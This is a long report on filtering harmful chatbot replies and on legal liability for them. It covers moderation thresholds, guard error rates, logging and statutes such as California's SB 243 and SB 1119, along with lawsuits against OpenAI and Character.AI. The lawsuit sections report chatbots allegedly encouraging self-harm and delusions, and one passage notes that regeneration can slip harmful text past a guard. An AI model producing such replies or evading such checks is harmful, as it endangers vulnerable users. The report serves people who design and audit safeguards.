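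OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list of the ten main risks in August. Improper output handling fell from fifth place to tenth, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security company Invicti. The entry now also covers programs that automatically fetch images or other files named in a model's output, since an attacker can use these requests to steal private data. Invicti attributes the fall to other risks becoming more urgent, so the lower ranking is not a reason to skip the encoding.

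OWASP also publishes a standard with 191 testable requirements for AI systems, and recommends the second of its three levels for customer-facing products. In a draft written before version 1.0, the chapter *Model Behavior, Output Control & Safety Assurance* required even the simplest systems to get the user's explicit confirmation before a model sends an email. It also required a classifier to scan every reply for hate, harassment and sexual violence. The list did not include self-harm, so an operator could have met the requirement without checking for it.

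### Automatic checks and optional ones

Providers differ in how much they moderate by default. Azure filters both prompts and replies unless Microsoft approves a customer's request to turn the filter off. OpenAI returns moderation scores only when the operator requests them, and doesn't block anything based on them. The scores also cover text the model passes to another program, such as the body of an email, as long as that text appears in the conversation.

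According to Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, built-in protections against severe harms such as child exploitation and dangerous weapons are always active, and the operator sets further filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. Google's *Safety settings* lists these adjustable filters as off by default on recent Gemini models. A shop that moves its chatbot from Azure to Gemini could therefore lose its filter for abusive replies even if it doesn't change its own safety code.

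Salesforce, which sells customer-service software, automatically scores every reply for toxicity and stores the result, but leaves any action to its customers, according to its *Toxicity Scoring with Models API*. Buyers also need to check which harms a filter covers. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists six preset categories (hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and attacks on the prompt), and none is named for self-harm.

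### How sure to be before withholding a reply

The rule for acting on signs that a user is at risk also applies to replies. Let p be the probability that a reply is harmful, c_FP the cost of wrongly withholding a harmless reply, and c_FN the cost of showing a harmful one. If correct decisions cost nothing, the application should withhold the reply when

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

If sending a harmful reply is 200 times as bad as withholding a harmless one, the shop should withhold any reply whose probability of being harmful is above 1/201, or about 0.005. That includes a reply that is 99% likely to be harmless. The operator must choose this ratio by judgment, for example by asking how many good replies it would give up to prevent one harmful one.

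It would be a mistake to type 0.005 into a guard's settings. The formula needs a calibrated probability, and most guards return a score that means something else. Suppose a guard's scores are calibrated for data in which half the replies are harmful, while only one in 10,000 of the shop's replies is. The correction for Perspective API's scores works here in reverse. The shop should withhold a reply when the odds of harm exceed 1 to 200, and the score s that corresponds to these odds satisfies

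s / (1 − s) = (1/200) × 9,999 ≈ 50, so s ≈ 0.98.

If one reply in 1,000 were harmful, the right cutoff score would be 0.83. The right cutoff can therefore vary widely with the base rate, even when the harm from each kind of error stays the same.

A guard may not be calibrated for any data. The operator then has to collect its own model's replies, have people label them, and measure how often replies with a given score are harmful. This takes many labels when the acceptable rate of harm is low. If 0.5% of the replies in some range of scores were harmful, a sample of 600 would contain no harmful ones about 5% of the time (0.995⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The operator would therefore need roughly 600 harmless replies in a row before it could be fairly confident that the range is safe to show.

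Even if a guard returns only yes or no, the operator can work out whether blocking flagged replies is worthwhile. The table gives the weighted total of errors per million replies for two guards, counting a wrongly withheld reply as 1 and a harmful reply shown as 200. Both guards miss 19.5% of harmful replies. The first flags 14.3% of harmless ones, as HaloGuard 2.0 did on its benchmarks, and the second flags 0.5%, the rate *PGuard* reports for another guard on everyday instructions.

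| Harmful replies per million | No guard | Guard with 14.3% false positives | Guard with 0.5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200,000 | 181,900 | 44,000 |
| 100 | 20,000 | 146,900 | 8,900 |

When one reply in 1,000 is harmful, the first guard prevents only slightly more damage than it causes. When one in 10,000 is harmful, using that guard does seven times as much damage as having no guard, because it withholds so many good answers. The second guard prevents more damage than it causes at both rates.

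Each category also needs its own threshold, because some mistakes do more harm than others. If the shop considers showing a rude reply 20 times as bad as withholding a harmless one, its threshold for rudeness is 1/21, or about 0.05. If it considers showing instructions for self-harm 10,000 times as bad, that threshold is about 0.0001. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes a default method that uses both the probability and the severity of harm. This fits the reasoning here, since severity is part of c_FN. An operator can also switch to probability alone.

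Each language needs its own threshold too, because the same score can correspond to very different probabilities in French and Portuguese. Six hundred labels per language and category is far more than most small companies can produce. They will probably have to start with a vendor's threshold, test it on about two hundred cases in each language, and accept a rough estimate of p.

### After a flag

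Lenin and colleagues leave the choice of action to the application, which can stop the reply, replace the rest of it, or let it finish and send it to a reviewer. The last option may prevent later bad replies but doesn't protect the user who reads the current one.

Stopping a stream is quick but leaves the customer with a fragment. When Anthropic's classifiers do this, the response contains a refusal code and whatever text the model had already written. Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* warns that the response includes no refusal message, so the operator has to write one. In the document's example, the customer would see the word "Hello" followed by two dots.

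The stopped exchange also remains in the conversation unless someone removes it. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* requires the operator to reset the context before continuing, for example by removing or rephrasing the refused turn. This generally makes sense, but when a customer has just mentioned self-harm, deleting the turn removes the most important thing they wrote from the model's context. Replacing it with a short neutral note, similar to OpenAI's safety summaries, would keep the warning without the harmful text.

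A fixed replacement message is predictable, and the operator can have native speakers write it in every language the shop serves. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* suggests sending the customer the best-matching support article instead of a newly written answer, so the replacement needn't be an apology. If the flag was a false alarm, the article may still give the customer what they wanted.

Regenerating the reply is appealing because many bad replies are accidents of random sampling. It works badly when the model is likely to give a harmful answer to that particular prompt. Suppose each attempt is harmful with probability q, and the guard misses a share m of harmful replies and flags a share f of harmless ones. If the application keeps trying until a reply gets past the guard, then

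P(harmful reply shown) = q × m / (q × m + (1 − q) × (1 − f)).

Suppose 40% of a model's replies to a prompt are harmful, and the guard misses 19.5% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 14.3% of harmless ones. An application that regenerates until a reply passes will show a harmful reply 13% of the time, compared with 8% if it shows a fixed message after the first flag. If 90% of the replies are harmful, the figures are 67% and 18%. Each regeneration gives the model another chance to produce harmful text that the guard can't detect. One retry, followed by a fixed message, gets most of the benefit with much less of this risk. It also limits spending, since Microsoft charges for the tokens a model writes before the filter stops it. A single retry delays the reply by only a couple of seconds, so weak evidence is enough to justify one.

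Flags for self-harm need different treatment. If the customer seems to be at risk, the application should ask about immediate danger and offer a helpline, whether or not the model's draft was harmful. It needs the customer's country to choose the right number, and language is not enough to determine that, since a Spanish speaker could be in Spain or the United States. A shop can take the country from the delivery address, but it should let the customer correct it, since the order may be a gift for someone abroad.

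OpenAI recommends having a person review output before use wherever possible. This is hard in live chat, where customers expect an answer within seconds, but realistic for emails and public posts. The operator has to staff the queue, because telling a user at 3 a.m. that "a colleague will be with you shortly" does more harm than good if the colleague starts at nine, especially when the user is in distress.

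### Missing verdicts

If Azure's filter is down or too slow, the request still completes, and the customer gets an unfiltered reply. The service returns its ordinary success code, and only an error message inside the filter results shows that filtering failed. An application that checks only whether the text was flagged will therefore show it. OpenAI can also return an error in place of moderation scores, and its sample code stops when this happens.

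Software therefore has to distinguish "checked and not flagged" from "not checked". Google Cloud returns no safety information when the operator sets a filter to "off", so a missing flag there isn't evidence of safety either. Salesforce warns that even when a detector has checked the text and found no toxicity, the text may still contain some.

The cost formula can help decide whether to show an unchecked reply. Without a score, the best estimate of p is the base rate for that kind of conversation. If one in 10,000 replies about deliveries is harmful and the threshold is 0.005, the shop can show these replies during an outage. But if the customer has mentioned self-harm and 2% of the model's replies in such conversations are harmful, the shop should withhold them and send a fixed message about getting help.

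Failures in an unsupported language are harder to notice, because the checker still returns a result. Microsoft trained and tested Azure's filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm in eight languages: English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. Microsoft says quality may vary in other languages and tells customers to do their own testing. In a single complaint on Microsoft Tech Community, a user wrote that the filter had missed a Cantonese term for self-injury. The user added the term to a blocklist, which caught it in messages, but then kept getting errors instead of filter results.

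AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists only English, French and Spanish for the older "Classic" tier. It lists many more for the "Standard" tier, some as "optimized and supported", such as Vietnamese, and others only as "supported", such as Welsh. The Standard tier can also process text in another AWS region, according to AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies*. An operator that has promised to keep its customers' data in one country should check where that data could be processed before switching tiers.

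If no checker works well enough in a language, the shop can translate the reply and check the translation, which has the drawbacks described earlier. It can also use only fixed answers in that language and pass everything else to a person who speaks it.

### What to log

An operator needs records to investigate a bad reply. OWASP's *Input threats* recommends logging the output, the model version and any filtering or blocking, and keeping the logs long enough for analysis, within legal and contractual limits.

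The most useful records are also the most sensitive. A log of messages flagged for self-harm is a list of people who may be suicidal, possibly with their names and home addresses. Any employee with access, or anyone who steals the log, could read it. For most replies, the shop can record only the time, language, model version, scores and action taken. It needs the text of flagged replies to review mistakes, and the text of a small random sample of unflagged replies to find what the guard missed. It can remove names and addresses from both and delete the text after a few weeks.

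Sharing some data with the provider can protect the shop's service. OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains that if an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests to GPT-5, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning. If the requests continue, OpenAI cuts off the whole organisation, usually after seven days. If the shop labels each request with an identifier for the customer, OpenAI can block that customer instead. OpenAI asks for a username or email address that has been hashed, or scrambled so that the original is hard to recover. But anyone with a list of email addresses could hash them all and look for matches, so a random number that only the shop can link to an account would be safer.

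### A design for a small shop

Suppose the shop serves customers in English, French and Polish and sends 2,000 replies a day. About 1,200 of these concern order status, and the software can write them without a language model by combining fixed sentences with a date from the database, as in "Your parcel will arrive on Tuesday". A language model generates the other 800, which the shop limits to about 150 tokens each and shows only when they are complete.

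| Point | Check | After a flag | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's message | Language and signs of self-harm risk | Ask about danger, give a helpline, offer a person | Retry once, then offer a person |
| Finished reply | A guard for dangerous help and a toxicity classifier for abuse | Regenerate once, then send a fixed message | Show ordinary answers, but send a fixed message if there was an earlier warning sign |
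| Whole conversation | Signs of self-harm risk, every five turns | Ask about danger, give a helpline, offer a person | Retry after the next turn |
| Email | Encoding, then approval by an employee | The employee rewrites it | Hold the email |

The shop needs two detectors for replies because a guard such as HaloGuard 2.0 does not flag text that is only rude. The check on the whole conversation uses both the customer's messages and the model's. It will rarely find anything, since few customers will talk to a shoe shop's assistant for 40 turns, but those who do may be looking for company, which is a good reason to check.

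The shop needs to take extra care with Polish because Microsoft didn't train Azure's filters on it. Until the shop has tested its detectors on a few hundred Polish cases, including harmless complaints with a lot of swearing, it gives fixed answers to customers who write in Polish and passes other questions to a Polish-speaking employee. These customers get worse service as a result, so the shop should treat the arrangement as temporary.

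Over a year, the model writes 292,000 replies. If one in 10,000 is harmful, about 29 are harmful in total. A guard that misses 19.5% of harmful replies and flags 0.5% of harmless ones would let about six harmful replies through on the first attempt and raise about 1,460 false alarms, or four a day. One employee can easily review these. The shop depends mainly on its customers to find the six that the guard misses, so it puts a "report this reply" button under every message. OpenAI recommends that a person monitor such reports, and the same employee can do this.

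## Who answers for harmful output in contracts, statutes and courts

The shoe shop's chatbot will occasionally show a customer something harmful, however carefully the shop checks its replies. The provider that trained the model, the shop that displayed the reply and a user who worked to get round the safeguards may each be partly responsible. The contract between the provider and the shop mostly settles which of them pays. Statutes and the courts determine whether an injured person can claim anything.

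### What providers require of operators

An operator accepts its provider's terms when it opens an account. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 banned using its services to threaten or harass, or to promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. They also banned tailored medical or legal advice unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved.

Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 had similar bans. It also required customer-facing chatbots to disclose that they were AI, and operators that served minors to follow additional guidelines. A qualified professional had to review any advice on health or law before a product gave it to consumers.

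Google's 2025 terms for the Gemini API were stricter about age, barring operators from using it in any website or app directed at or likely to be used by under-18s. This could cause problems even for a shop that sells school shoes. Providers revise such terms often, so an operator should check the current version before launch and keep a copy.

Many contracts also include an indemnity, a promise by the operator to cover the provider's costs if someone sues over the operator's product. A customer who never signed the contract can still sue either company. If the damages exceed what a small operator owns, its indemnity is worth little to the provider, and the claimant's lawyers have good reason to pursue the provider too.

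### California's two laws

California's companion chatbot law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), has applied since January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. The definition depends on what the system can do, so it may cover a general assistant that nobody markets as a companion. It excludes bots used only for customer service, and video game characters that can't discuss subjects such as self-harm.

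The law applies to the "operator", meaning anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims points out that this includes more than chatbot developers. A two-person company that rents a model to run a friendship app is therefore an operator, even though it did not train the model.

A shoe shop is exempt as long as its chatbot is used only for customer service. If the shop gives the chatbot a personality and has it remember customers and ask about their day, the shop could lose the exemption. It is also unclear from the text what happens when a lonely customer uses an ordinary help chat for company.

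An operator may not let a companion chatbot talk to users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish details of the protocol. The law doesn't define self-harm content or state how many harmful replies a protocol may miss.

From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made. These figures will be hard to compare between companies, because a company can make more referrals if it has more users at risk, a better detector, or a detector that raises more false alarms.

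Anyone who suffers an injury because of a violation can sue the operator for a court order, legal fees and damages. The damages are the actual loss or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

In September 2026 California added Adam's Law, or SB 1119, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, reports that OpenAI supported it. The full text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). From July 2027, a companion chatbot that admits under-18s must by default:

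- end a child's session after one hour and limit use to two hours a day
- turn off push notifications
- turn off the use of earlier conversations in later ones, with some exceptions.

Only a parent can change these settings. Operators must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from encouraging self-harm, discouraging a child from telling an adult about a safety concern, or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. The last two resemble failures that Mock and colleagues found in simulated conversations with teenagers. An operator that doesn't determine its users' ages must apply the child protections to everyone.

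When an operator determines that there is a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, the statute requires it either to notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or to give the child a quick, direct connection to a crisis line. It may notify the parent only if this doesn't risk serious harm to the child, an important exception for a child who is in danger at home. Lecher writes that operators will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, but the statute lets them offer the crisis line instead.

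An operator that knows from a child's conversations that the child has died or seriously self-harmed must also notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years. A companion app therefore can't delete all its logs after a few weeks.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A negligent failure that affected 10,000 children could cost up to $50 million. A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent on the child's behalf, can also sue over violations of the main safeguards. These suits carry no $1,000 minimum award, and a claim for emotional harm requires serious distress.

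According to *SB 1119*, a California Assembly analysis written for legislators, the American Innovators Network argued that the bill imposed disproportionate costs on startups. The final law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million from its independent audits until 2032, but small companies must still assess the risks to children before launching a chatbot.

The change from SB 243 to SB 1119 may leave a six-month gap in protections for minors. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's special rules for minors, including a reminder every three hours to take a break. California laws usually take effect on the January 1 after the governor signs them, so the old rules would end on January 1, 2027, while most of the new protections begin on July 1, 2027. SB 243's self-harm protocol stays in force throughout.

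### New York's law

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires providers of AI companions to have a protocol for detecting and addressing suicidal thoughts or self-harm that users express. The protocol must refer these users to a crisis service.

This provision is triggered by what the user writes, while California's also covers what the chatbot produces. A companion chatbot that recommended self-harm to a user who had shown no sign of distress would probably break California's rule but might not break this one. The difference could matter because OpenAI's internal "helpful-only" model made such recommendations in reply to harmless questions.

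New York also requires a notice that the user is not communicating with a human. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (Public.Law, 2025), the notice must appear at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues.

New York's attorney general enforces the state's AI companion law, and users have no right to sue under it, according to Mondaq's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. A New Yorker who is harmed therefore has to rely on older law, such as negligence. WSHU (2025), a public radio station, reports that fines under the companion law will help fund suicide prevention programmes.

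In June 2026 New York's legislature passed another bill, which would stop AI companions from using features considered unsafe for minors. It still needed the governor's approval. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* quotes the Business Council of New York State, which objected that the bill defined chatbots too broadly and feared it would cut minors off from essential online tools.

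### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, has no separate rule for self-harm content, but it bans AI systems that use manipulative techniques, or exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation, to distort their behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Companies that supply or use such systems can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The ban could apply to a companion app designed to keep lonely teenagers dependent on it, but it would be much harder to apply to a single harmful reply from a shop's chatbot.

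The Act also requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to a machine. A "provider" can include a company that has a chatbot built and offers it under its own name. The shop might therefore be the provider of its chatbot, while OpenAI or Google is the provider of the model inside it.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software as a product. People can claim compensation for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm without proving that anyone was careless, but they have to show that the product was defective and caused the damage. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that they are likely. This could help someone who has a chat log but no access to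 the model.

A company that markets a product under its own name counts as its manufacturer under the directive, and the maker of a defective component can also be liable. An injured user could therefore have a claim against both the operator of a branded chatbot and the provider of the model. The companies can divide the cost between themselves by contract, but they can't contract out of their liability to the user.

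The UK's Online Safety Act, as passed in 2023, covers search engines and services where users encounter content from other users. These services must act against illegal content, including content that encourages or assists suicide. They must also use systems designed to prevent children from encountering content that promotes self-injury or gives instructions for it. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine them up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

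AI-written text can fall under the UK's Online Safety Act when it is posted where other users can read it, as the bot Comment Robert's replies were on Weibo. The original Act largely didn't cover private conversations with a chatbot that doesn't search the web. In February 2026 the government announced that it would close this gap, so operators with British users may need to check the current rules.

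### The legal theories

Most American lawsuits over chatbots rely on law much older than these statutes. *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed by Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation that represents many of the claimants, is typical. It alleges defective design, failure to warn, negligence, unfair competition and negligent undertaking.

A claimant alleging strict liability for defective design doesn't have to show carelessness. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. A safer alternative is strong evidence that the risks outweigh the benefits. Adam Raine's parents alleged that OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do so for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who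 Died by Suicide* (2025).

Negligence requires a duty of care, a failure to meet it, and harm caused by that failure. A well-known American formula treats it as careless to skip a precaution when

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of that harm. Suppose a companion app could prevent a 1% annual chance of a $5 million injury by spending $20,000 a year on a better guard. The expected harm is $50,000, so skipping the guard would be careless. Juries rarely do this arithmetic, and P is very hard to estimate for a rare failure, but the formula shows why cheap precautions are hard to justify leaving out.

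A claim of failure to warn can succeed even if nobody could have made the product safer, because the company could still have warned users. An operator that installs a crisis detector and then ignores its alerts could face a claim of negligent undertaking, which means taking on a protective task and doing it carelessly. The operator should therefore assign someone to respond to alerts before it switches the detector on.

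A consumer deception claim concerns what a company says about its product. A state that brings one generally has to show that the company misled people, but not that a particular reply caused a particular death, so the claim is easier to prove than wrongful death.

### The defences

AI companies have argued that a chatbot's output is protected speech. *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), a set of slides from George Mason University, reproduces Character.AI's argument in one lawsuit. The company compared the suit to failed suits over music, films and video games, and argued that product liability does not apply to services or intangible ideas.

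Another defence is Section 230, a 1996 federal law that prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It protects a website that hosts a user's threat, but a chatbot's provider has a weaker argument because its own model generated the text.

Courts have also narrowed this protection when claimants challenge a platform's design. In the California social media cases, Meta argued again that Section 230 barred a user's claims, and Judge Kuhl referred the company to an earlier ruling on the same question (Kuhl, 2026). In that 2023 ruling, the court allowed negligence claims over the platforms' design to proceed but held that the platforms were not "products".

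Companies can still dispute duty, injury and causation, as defence lawyers note in Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. They cite a gambling case in which a federal court dismissed claims over addiction because product liability under New York law required a physical injury. A person whom a chatbot insults or humiliates may therefore have no product liability claim in New York.

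Companies can also argue that the user broke the terms of use. This argument is stronger when the user deliberately jailbroke the model than when they asked an ordinary question, and it is weaker when the company could have foreseen the misuse.

California's 2025 legislation limited the liability defences available to both developers and users of AI, according to *Calif. Passes New Laws On Children's Use Of Social Media, AI* (Varona, 2025). Under one of these laws, AB 316, a defendant can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The shoe shop couldn't use that argument either, even though it uses AI and didn't develop it.

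### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google in 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Her claims included product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices, according to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of them to proceed.

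At this stage a court assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would support a claim, so the ruling doesn't establish that the chatbot caused the death. Conway treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app itself rather than the ideas it expressed. A missing age check is easy to classify as a defect in the app, but a harmful sentence is harder to classify.

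Conway declined to hold at that stage that the output was speech, and left the defendants free to argue the point later. Tech Justice Law, which represented Garcia, overstates the ruling in summarising it as holding that the outputs are not protected speech.

The ruling also kept Google and the founders in the case. Garcia had alleged that Google significantly helped Character.AI operate and knew about the dangers. Of these cases, this one comes closest to addressing whether a company is liable for assisting with someone else's chatbot.

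In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. The settlement ended the case without a finding of fault and before a jury or an appeal court could consider the speech argument.

Character.AI announced bankruptcy in October 2026. A bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against the company, and people with unpaid injury claims share what remains after secured creditors are paid. The pause doesn't usually protect other defendants, so anyone with an unresolved claim has a stronger reason to pursue the founders or Google as well.

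### Raine and the other California cases

Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death and argued that he had misused the product and broken its terms. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described significant risk factors that predated his use of it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

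The referrals are relevant evidence, but they don't show that the other replies were safe. Earlier risk factors don't settle causation either, since a product can harm someone who was already vulnerable. In California, the claimant has to show that the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, but not that it was the only cause.

On the day Raine's family sued, OpenAI published a statement that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The family could use the statement as evidence of a defect, but it was published after Raine's death, so it does not show what the company knew beforehand.

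In early 2026 a judge in San Francisco granted a petition to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI, including Raine's. Coordination allows one trial judge to handle the lawsuits' common questions, but it doesn't decide whether any of the claims is true. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that the San Francisco judge also put the cases on hold until the trial judge was assigned. The Superior Court of California (2026) lists cases from San Francisco, San Diego, Alameda and Los Angeles.

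The complaints concern suicides and also allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and contributed to users' psychological decline, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, which it expected to join the group. One alleges that ChatGPT led a 15-year-old boy into harmful conversations unprompted. If his family proves this, an argument that he misused the product would be weak.

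A related federal case concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss or pause the case because of a similar one in state court. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a judge refused in April 2026 because the state case might not resolve every claim. The ruling was procedural and did not decide OpenAI's responsibility.

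Chatbots can also contribute to harming people who never use them. A woman sued OpenAI over an ex-boyfriend who allegedly used ChatGPT to harass and humiliate her. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that a California judge temporarily ordered the company to keep his account suspended that same month. The user may bear most of the blame for such abuse, but a company that has received a credible warning has a harder time arguing that it could not have foreseen further abuse.

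### The state lawsuits

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits in their own courts. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main allegation is that OpenAI deceptively presented its products as safe, particularly to parents, when they were harmful.

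The states cite replies that allegedly promoted, assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence, gave dangerous medical advice, or encouraged delusions. They also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. As evidence of deception, they point to the age rating OpenAI gave the app and its unfulfilled promise to devote more computing power to safety research.

Bernard and Hendrix report that the complaints also describe some of OpenAI's guardrails as easy to circumvent. Guardrails could help the company's case if they worked when it made the disputed claims, but any it added later would be less relevant to whether those claims were misleading.

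The eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are not independent investigations. But nine state courts could reach different results, since each applies its own consumer law. A company that operates nationally would then probably have to follow the strictest ruling in practice.

### When the operator uses another company's model

Nearly all these lawsuits are against companies that run their own chatbots, so none of the rulings decides how to divide responsibility between a model provider and an independent operator. Garcia's claims against Google suggest that a provider faces more legal risk if it helps run a product it knows is harming people than if it only sells access to a model.

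An operator's liability depends heavily on what it sells. American product liability law often covers every seller of a defective product, so a company that charges for a companion app built on a rented model could be treated as the seller of a finished product. The shoe shop's help window looks more like part of a service. Judges have disagreed about whether apps and platforms are products, so neither company can be confident of the outcome.

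In a negligence case, a court would examine the shop's own choices as operator. The shop is in a weak position if it turned off the provider's filter, told the model to insult customers, or ignored reports of dangerous replies. Testing the chatbot in every language it offers and keeping a record of the results would help its defence. In a deception case, the shop is responsible for its own advertising, so it can't blame the model provider for a promise it made that the chatbot is "completely safe for kids".

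Section 230 might protect an operator better than a provider, because another company's model generated the reply. However, the law doesn't protect anyone who is responsible even "in part" for creating or developing the content. An operator that wrote detailed instructions for the model, or fine-tuned it, may lose this protection. An operator that forwards replies unchanged has a better argument, although it still chose to offer the model to its customers.

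The operator often knows things the provider can't, such as the customer's age or an earlier complaint, while the provider knows more about the model's training and its failures elsewhere. Holding each company responsible for the dangers it could detect and reduce would be sensible, but no court has yet adopted such a rule for chatbots.

If a court finds several parties at fault, one may have to pay more because another can't pay. Suppose a California jury in a negligence case awards $400,000 for medical bills and lost earnings and $600,000 for suffering, and puts 60% of the fault on the provider, 30% on the shop and 10% on the user. The shop's own share is $300,000. But California makes each defendant liable for all of the financial losses, minus the user's share, and only for its own percentage of the suffering. If the provider can't pay, the shop could owe $360,000 for the financial losses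 and $180,000 for the suffering, a total of $540,000. It could then try to recover the extra $240,000 from the provider, if the provider has money and their contract doesn't prevent it.
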